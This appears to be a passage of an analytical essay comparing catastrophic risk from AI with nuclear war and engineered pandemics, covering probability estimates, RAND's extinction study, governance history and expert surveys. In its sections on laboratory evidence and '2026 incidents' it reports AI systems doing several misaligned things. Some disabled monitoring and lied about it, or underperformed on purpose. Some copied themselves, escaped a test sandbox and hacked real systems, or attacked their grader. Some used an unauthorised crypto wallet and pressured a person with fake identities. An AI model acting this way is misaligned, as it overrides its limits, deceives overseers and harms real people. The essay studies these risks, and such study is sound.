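Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to make systems safe enough in practice. He expected tests to expose many problems before release and the threat of lawsuits and regulation to discourage companies from taking risks. But he also expected less responsible developers to go ahead anyway and pressure others to follow. He thought a disaster costing a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, might well provoke a response strong enough to prevent anything worse. He therefore put the chance of enormous damage leading to permanent disempowerment at only 40%.

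The final 5% is the probability that people permanently lose power, which could happen without extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The 5% also allows for the chance that nobody can build such systems or has much reason to. Taking the first two premises for granted raises the figure to about 10% (5% divided by 52%).

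In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no reason there. Even if he had become certain that people could build these systems and would have strong incentives to do so, the product would have risen only to 9.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises too. He never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

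Critics object to multiplying a chain of premises because people hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%, so every added premise tends to lower the product. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. Carlsmith knew about this problem. He also knew that it is hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened, a difficulty shared by estimates of nuclear war. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. But by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

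*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a different objection. The chain lists what must happen for a catastrophe, but one could equally list what must happen for humanity to reach lasting safety. If, to use invented numbers, safety requires four independent successes and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of failure. The same reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes the risk look small when the steps lead to disaster and large when they lead to safety.

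Carlsmith also concedes that his chain, like any other, misses some routes to the same disaster. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that a narrow definition can make a risk look smaller by moving part of it into another category.

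Other biases could make the figure too high. Carlsmith felt that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and noted that the people he discussed the subject with most were heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to adjust his probabilities for this but found it difficult.

### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

Carlsmith needed to say little about how AI might kill everyone, because disempowerment was enough for his argument. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario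 in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it.

Vermeer's team looked first at nuclear weapons. A government might give an AI system a role in deciding whether to use them, or the system might deceive the people in charge or break into the control systems. Even if the system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

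The team took pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the researchers thought the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. They judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. To cause extinction, an AI system would also have to find and separately attack the communities that would isolate themselves. The team could not tell whether extinction by this route was likely, but did not rule it out.

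The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, in which someone deliberately overheats the planet. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A mass of them smaller than the plastic people produce each year could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, whereas people could escape warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the researchers could not see what AI would add to it. The study therefore supports its hypothesis less strongly than its reputation for scepticism suggests.

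The team concluded that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless some actor deliberately sought it and could overcome severe obstacles. Vermeer argues that an AI system's attempt would fail unless it met four conditions. The system would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers, and persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped. It would also have to keep working after the people who maintained its power stations and computers had died.

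Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, but he also thinks it plausible that someone could unintentionally create an AI system with all four of these capabilities. The system would then attack deliberately, even though its makers had not intended to make it capable of doing so. Carlsmith mentions another possibility, that an AI system could cause extinction without aiming to, through indifference to the food, water and climate that people depend on. RAND ruled this out for geoengineering because anyone producing gases on that scale would have to hide the work from people who would otherwise stop it, which assumes that people are still able to.

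The Existential Risk Observatory disputes this assumption in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. If an AI system could take power with similarly limited violence, or by persuasion and bribery, it could cause extinction later by any means and at any speed. It would already control the chemical plants, would no longer need to hide, and would have as much time as it wanted to build machines that could run without people.

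This is a good objection to treating RAND's obstacles as protection against every AI catastrophe, but it does not explain how a system would take control. The Dutch example is a weak guide because Germany had an army to occupy the country, while an AI system would need robots that could do the same job or a great many human collaborators. One reader complained that the critics had not offered a concrete example. Control would not give a system any reason to want people dead, though it would make its indifference to them far more dangerous. Two months after the extinction study, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which argued that comprehensive emergency plans could help to reduce the damage from such incidents.

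### How good is the laboratory evidence?

Bengio and colleagues say that a severe loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they reported early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level required. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when researchers told them that a high score would restrict their release. Researchers presented another model with files described as its own code, and it copied them onto new servers.

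The same systems often failed in basic ways. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Some of these results come from models that were at least about a year old when the report appeared. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that some of the abilities needed to evade control were improving. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the evidence as about separate abilities, not about any system's power to cause a full loss of control.

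Uuk and colleagues assessed the strength of this kind of evidence by grading 19 studies on whether each test measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of the ability in question, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards danger but has serious gaps, not that the probability is low. The broadest evidence concerned strategic deception. The two available studies of whether models can copy themselves and survive unaided had conflicting results. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would apply to real use.

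Uuk and colleagues rated "situational awareness" as weakly implausible, because the best-designed study counted against it and the others could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. This seems to contradict Bengio and colleagues, who report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Both judgements could be right, since a model can recognise the style of a test with little self-knowledge, and that may be enough to change its behaviour.

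The 19 studies cover systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues suspect that the studies over-represent striking results, because those attract more attention. They also point out that some gaps in the evidence may be impossible to close responsibly, since researchers can't let a dangerous AI system escape just to see how it would behave in the real world.

### The 2026 incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes the agents as looking for answers to their test. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, an unreleased research prototype accounted for most of the activity, and the agents also tried to break into the system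 that was grading them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, almost a week after the break-in ended.

OpenAI said that the agents' actions were unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. In an essay quoted by Financiarul's Romanian news report *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, Yoshua Bengio suggested how training might have encouraged this behaviour. If a system cheats and the grading program fails to detect it, the system still gets the reward, and training makes it more likely to cheat again. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits earlier experiments in which flawed scores misled AI systems.

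By October, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it to pay for something its task required. Its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, followed by the argument that the owner had probably abandoned the money and that someone else might steal it anyway. In another, a model kept trying after a government website denied it access, and eventually downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second AI model that checked its answers did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. Of the four cases OpenAI published that week, it had discovered three only in August or September.

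Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) summarises incidents that Anthropic, a rival developer, has disclosed about its own models. During a test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. The company found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Another model, meant to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the police site marked the tip as spam.

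These cases are much better evidence than laboratory tests are that AI systems will take harmful actions their makers did not want. The targets were real, and at least some of the models carried on after a refusal or correction. Many critics of the industry blame poor security. Better security would probably have stopped several of the incidents, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. Even safety training can have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

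Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and that the July agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which could cover the July attack. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI did regain control. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale that avoids some of this dispute by grading events on how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The reported incidents fall well short of its worst category, "strict" loss of control, which requires both severe harm and lasting difficulty in stopping it.

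The looser definitions also produce large numbers. California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Neither figure measures how serious a typical case was, so neither can be used as a probability of catastrophe.

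The incidents provide clear evidence of only one of RAND's four requirements, deception. The agents did not seek extinction, and they seem mostly to have been trying to finish a task or get a good score. They did not seize chemical plants or weapons, and they ran on computers that people powered and maintained. The incidents therefore support the part of Carlsmith's argument about systems acting in unintended ways, but provide very little evidence about whether such behaviour could grow into permanent disempowerment, let alone extinction. The agents' modest aims offer little reassurance, because instrumental convergence implies that a more capable system could seek power to achieve an equally modest goal.

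Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar tendencies could take over "the entire internet" with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would approach the trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise. His forecast cannot be checked until 2027, but it has already influenced how people interpret ordinary failures. When outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, although he was 98% sure that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigators linked the regulator's outage to the installation of a router, JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft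 blamed a shortage of network capacity.

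## How far is AI like the bomb or an engineered germ?

Governments have decades of practice controlling nuclear weapons and dangerous germs, so people who want rules for AI often borrow from the rules for both. A borrowed rule works only if AI shares the features that made the rule work before. Inspectors can keep track of bomb-grade uranium, for instance, because it is rare, radioactive and hard to make.

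### Property by property

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered germs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Few | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Ability to copy itself | None | High, in living hosts | People can copy the files freely, and models have copied files in tests |
| Civilian value | High for reactors, almost none for warheads | High for biology, low for the most dangerous germs | Very high, often in the same system |
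| Main developers | Governments | Universities, public institutes, companies, some secret state programmes | Private companies |
| Visibility of the work | Fairly high | Low | Data centres are visible, but a model's abilities are not |
| Warning time | Minutes for an attack, years for a new arsenal | Days or weeks | Unknown |
| Defences | Mostly deterrence | Vaccines, drugs, isolation | Security, monitoring, shutdown while it still works |
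| Small-scale tests | Possible for a bomb, impossible for a war | Possible in animals, not for spread among people | Possible for weaker systems |

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, as Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). This is a large part of why only nine countries have one, and it lets inspectors look for a few kinds of factory instead of watching everyone who knows physics. Biologists need few scarce materials, so the closest thing to a checkpoint is the companies that make synthetic DNA. For AI, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* identifies computing power as the closest equivalent to uranium, and a single Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips. But a trained model is a set of files that spreads cheaply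 once its developer publishes them, as Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. Export controls on chips can delay a rival's next model, but they cannot recall one already in circulation. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), think such controls can gain a few months at most.

A stolen warhead is a single object that the police can search for, but a contagious germ multiplies on its own, and anyone who has a model's files can copy them. Bill Joy thought this ability to multiply set the technologies he feared apart from nuclear weapons. Nobody could recover every copy of a germ or a published model, so safeguards have to work before release.

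Nuclear reactors have civilian uses, but warheads have almost none. In AI, the same model may be both valuable and dangerous, since a system that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. A ban on advanced AI would give up medical, scientific and commercial benefits, while a ban on mirror bacteria would give up little. Governments are therefore more likely to restrict particular uses or abilities of AI, which are harder to define than a warhead.

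Governments built the first nuclear weapons and could later sign treaties about their own arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where private companies complicate the response. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to make companies obey it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that companies competing for first place may undervalue national interests. But private ownership also helps with control, because companies need customers and investors, and courts can order them to stop. Biology is between the two, since funding rules bind universities but not most private laboratories.

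The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, which were different. Any trained expert could check the reading. AI has no equivalent test. Satellites can find a data centre, but an inspector inside it could not yet establish what a model might do. Biology is about as hard to inspect, because defensive and offensive research look alike. A treaty on AI would need to limit something that inspectors can measure, most likely chips.

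Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a missile attack, but a country usually needs years to build its first bomb, which gives others time to bargain with it or impose sanctions. An epidemic may spread for weeks before doctors recognise it, so early detection is very valuable. Experience with AI is limited, but OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in only after it had ended. AI may also change faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a treaty that named particular systems could be out of date before countries ratified it.

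No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so governments rely on deterrence, which requires an identifiable enemy with something to lose. Vaccines and isolation work against a disease no matter who released it. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar all-purpose protection, which they call resilience, against the misuse of AI. It includes screening DNA orders, paying people to report software flaws, and helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves. These measures are well suited to stopping human attackers but are less certain to work against an AI system that plans around them.

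Engineers made aircraft safe partly by learning from crashes, which were terrible but limited. Single nuclear bombs could also be tested, but nobody can test a nuclear war, which is why scientists still disagree about how much soot its fires would put into the atmosphere. AI developers can test weaker systems first and release new ones gradually, which should reveal many faults. This will not reveal faults that appear only in systems able to recognise a test or resist correction, so developers would need a convincing argument in advance that such systems are safe.

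AI is more like a germ than a bomb in that it can multiply and is hard to inspect. But people who write about catastrophic risks from AI borrow mostly from nuclear policy.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or strategy to advise on AI. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English, then added others from their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that made no recommendations or didn't examine a nuclear case or theory closely enough, so the review may under-represent outright critics of the analogy.

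Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some study how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its early years, and others examine strategy between rival powers. A third group proposes international institutions and agreements, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The fourth covers domestic safety rules, drawing on the regulation of nuclear power stations. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level. Hatz finds the fourth group quite optimistic, perhaps because power stations, like AI systems, are commercial products that people want to keep using.

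Hatz lists most of the differences in the table: AI is software, progresses fast, comes from private companies and is hard to inspect. She adds that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than one class of weapon, and that no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. The writers she cites disagree about how much inspection is possible. Baker argues that inspecting AI could become as manageable as nuclear inspection if governments concentrated on chips and prepared inspection methods early. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controlling chips, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

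Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful, because people use it for purposes that do not require a close resemblance. It gives them terms such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts mutual assured destruction to a world in which each power could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body. People can also use it to warn against policies that failed before.

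Hatz is right about vocabulary and imagination, since neither depends on a prediction. But warnings require more similarity between nuclear weapons and AI than she allows. The failure of a nuclear policy is a reason to expect the same policy to fail for AI only if the cause of the failure is also present. She replies that learning that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI is also useful. That is true, but people learn this by studying AI, with nuclear history as a source of questions.

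### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine". Soon afterward he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, though nobody yet knew which element would sustain such a reaction. At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and within weeks Szilard was urging physicists in several countries not to publish their findings on the neutrons that fission releases.

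Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to Leo Szilard's request to keep fission research secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published a count of the neutrons released by fission, which helped to alert several governments, including Germany's. Szilard had more success after the war began. He and Fermi held back their measurements on graphite, a material that can slow neutrons in a reactor, and American physicists organised a voluntary system for withholding sensitive papers. German physicists wrongly ruled out graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the silence contributed to that mistake. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

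Bostrom describes Szilard's dilemma. Unless he explained the danger, his colleagues had little reason to stop publishing, but explaining it spread the dangerous idea. Katja Grace concludes, in a study that Hatz reviewed, that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best. Toby Ord draws a more practical lesson from the spies who later passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union. He argues that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would stay close behind even with wartime security, leaving little time for it. This seems right, and if anything it overestimates how well secrecy would work. Szilard had to persuade a small community of physicists who mostly knew one another, whereas AI researchers number in the many thousands and often change employers.

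### The failure of the Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Any nationally owned mine or dangerous plant would have broken the rules, so inspectors would not have had to guess at a government's intentions. Three months later Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

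The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. That July, during the talks, the Americans exploded two more at Bikini. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The studies that Hatz reviewed attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to the growing hostility of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The Baruch Plan is a single case, so nobody can say which cause was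 decisive. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any plan.

The dispute over who should go first would probably recur with AI. A leading country would not want to give up its advantage until it could verify that its rivals had stopped, and rivals would not want to open their laboratories while the leader kept it. Acheson and Lilienthal could define a violation as owning a mine or a plant, but AI has no equally clear violation, except perhaps owning a very large stock of chips. For a few years after 1944, however, statesmen took seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive, so people who have a workable plan ready before a shock may get a hearing after it.

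### The Asilomar conference

Biologists had more success in 1975, with a more modest aim. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause work on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

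About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to lift most of the pause and match the safeguards to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed cabinets and laboratories, and others were biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They still advised against a few experiments, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous germs. In 1976 NIH turned the agreement into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. NIH proposed extending these guidelines in August 2026.

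The pause held partly because it was short and narrow, few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public grants. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, so almost nobody lost money by waiting. Scientists also feared that if they failed to agree, politicians would impose harsher rules. None of the disasters that Berg's colleagues feared has happened, and NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years. That could mean the safeguards worked or that the danger had been small all along.

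Critics of Asilomar complain that scientists were judging their own work and that the organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. Asilomar has further weaknesses as a model for AI. Berg wrote in 2008 that the scientists of the 1970s could speak freely because most worked in public institutions, whereas many biologists now worked for companies. That applies even more to AI researchers. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and no leading company did. The biologists could also list the experiments that worried them and use weakened bacteria for the rest. With AI, the worry is mostly about general ability, which is what the companies are selling. Isolated environments, the closest equivalent to weakened bacteria, have already failed.

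### Balls from an urn

Bostrom asks a more abstract question, which is what kind of technology would be dangerous no matter who had it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something forbidden, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means an event at least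 as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so it need not mean extinction.

In Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Szilard discovers that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually fail. If the government closed physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Confiscating batteries and glass might become politically possible only after several cities had been destroyed. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

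A weapon that does more harm per attack can threaten civilisation even if it is somewhat harder to make. A five-person team that needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb might not threaten civilisation, but it would if it spent that year making a germ that could kill billions from a single release. This is a good reason to worry more about small groups making biological weapons than nuclear ones.

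Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table gives the nearest case from the hazards already described.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | A deadly germ that amateurs could make |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reasons to use destructive power | A safe nuclear first strike | Missiles that an enemy could destroy before launch |
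| 2b | Many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Antibiotic resistance, on a smaller scale |
| 0 | People overlook a hidden danger | An experiment that turns the planet into strange matter | The Castle Bravo test, on a much smaller scale |

AI could fit any of these types. A model that taught amateurs to make a pandemic germ would create a Type 1 vulnerability, and gradually handing decisions over to AI looks like Type 2b. For loss of control, the type depends on why the developers went ahead. It is Type 0 if they missed the danger and so would have released the system even without rivals. It is Type 2a if they knew about the risk but feared that a competitor would release a system first. Better research could reveal a danger that developers had missed, but removing their fear of rivals would require an agreement among competitors.

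Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much against Type 1. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new weapon would require to cause disaster. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in each of five ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to 100,000). Halving the number of willing attackers lowers that number by about 0.3 of a range, so it would prevent disaster in about 6% of cases (0.3 ÷ 5). Bostrom suggests that halving would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

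He concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device that sends video and sound to AI systems, which alert an official to suspicious behaviour. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks and does not claim that such a system would be right on balance. He leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

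*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that technologies are not independent draws from an urn, because one invention can make another safe. A cheap and effective vaccine, for example, could turn a black ball grey. If an urn holds only a black ball and its antidote, drawing one at a time carries a 50% chance that the black ball comes first, but drawing both together is safe. The essay infers that many inventors working quickly may be safer than a few working slowly. It also argues that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk, since governments have killed enormous numbers of their own people.

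This is a strong objection to treating the urn as a forecast. Bostrom accepts much of it, since he suggests imagining strings between the balls, and textures that hint at their colours. He uses these links to argue for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The case for going faster also requires every black ball to have an antidote that people can find and distribute in time, but after 81 years there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. In 2020 researchers designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and manufacturing took most of a year, so faster invention would have shortened only part of the wait.

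### Weapon or electricity?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor liken AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They think weapons are the wrong comparison. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

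They expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes could cause serious harm. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If adoption stays slow, institutions will have time to find problems and regulate, and drastic measures designed for a superintelligent machine could do more harm than good.

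The electricity comparison is weaker for misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which cannot be inferred from the history of electricity.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may be slow to install an official sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. A doctor can consult a chatbot regularly and still spend very little time on it, so these figures conflict less than they seem to. The two groups also disagree about how fast machines can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two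 decades to develop. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current systems learn, which could change.

The best reply is that AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have built it, without redesigning a factory or persuading a customer. If AI speeds up AI research enough, very capable systems could exist before most of the economy has adapted to the earlier ones. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that gradual effects at first do not show that a technology is normal. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore poor evidence against rapid self-improvement. Rapid self-improvement may still not happen, because experiments take time and computing power.

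Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

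## How do experts rank the three hazards, and why do they disagree?

Most published estimates rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. They differ on whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war comes second, and they often rank nuclear war as more likely than AI to cause a disaster that leaves many survivors. The table gives the best-known figures. All are medians except Ord's, which are one person's estimates.

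| Source | Asked in | Outcome | Period | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction | By 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% | Lowest of the three | 8% |
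| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.074% |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 0.55% |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of human power | No deadline | 10% | Not asked | Not asked |

The tournament's extinction figures for pandemics include natural ones, which add little.

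### Surveys and individual estimates

The oldest figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), the source of the survey estimates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants how likely each hazard was to kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, and cause human extinction. Participants gave nuclear war and engineered pandemics each a 30% chance of killing at least a million people, and AI 10%. AI ranked above both for extinction because participants thought it as likely to kill everyone as to kill a billion people, at 5% each. They apparently thought that an AI system able to kill a billion people would kill everyone, but they expected only about one in ten of the nuclear wars that killed a billion people to cause extinction. They also gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing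 extinction, though few researchers would now rank these level with AI.

Ord asked readers not to treat his estimates as precise. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) misquotes his total of one in six as the chance of human extinction by 2100, when it was his estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe over a century.

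In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed what had changed since his book but gave no new numbers, because none of the risks had moved far enough to alter a rounded figure. He thought nuclear risk had gone up because Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was about to lapse, and arsenals would probably grow. He had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction, but much larger arsenals might change that. He called the picture for pandemics mixed, since vaccines had arrived faster than expected but governments had spent little on preparing for the next outbreak. On AI, he was encouraged by new interest from governments and worried by the race between the largest technology companies.

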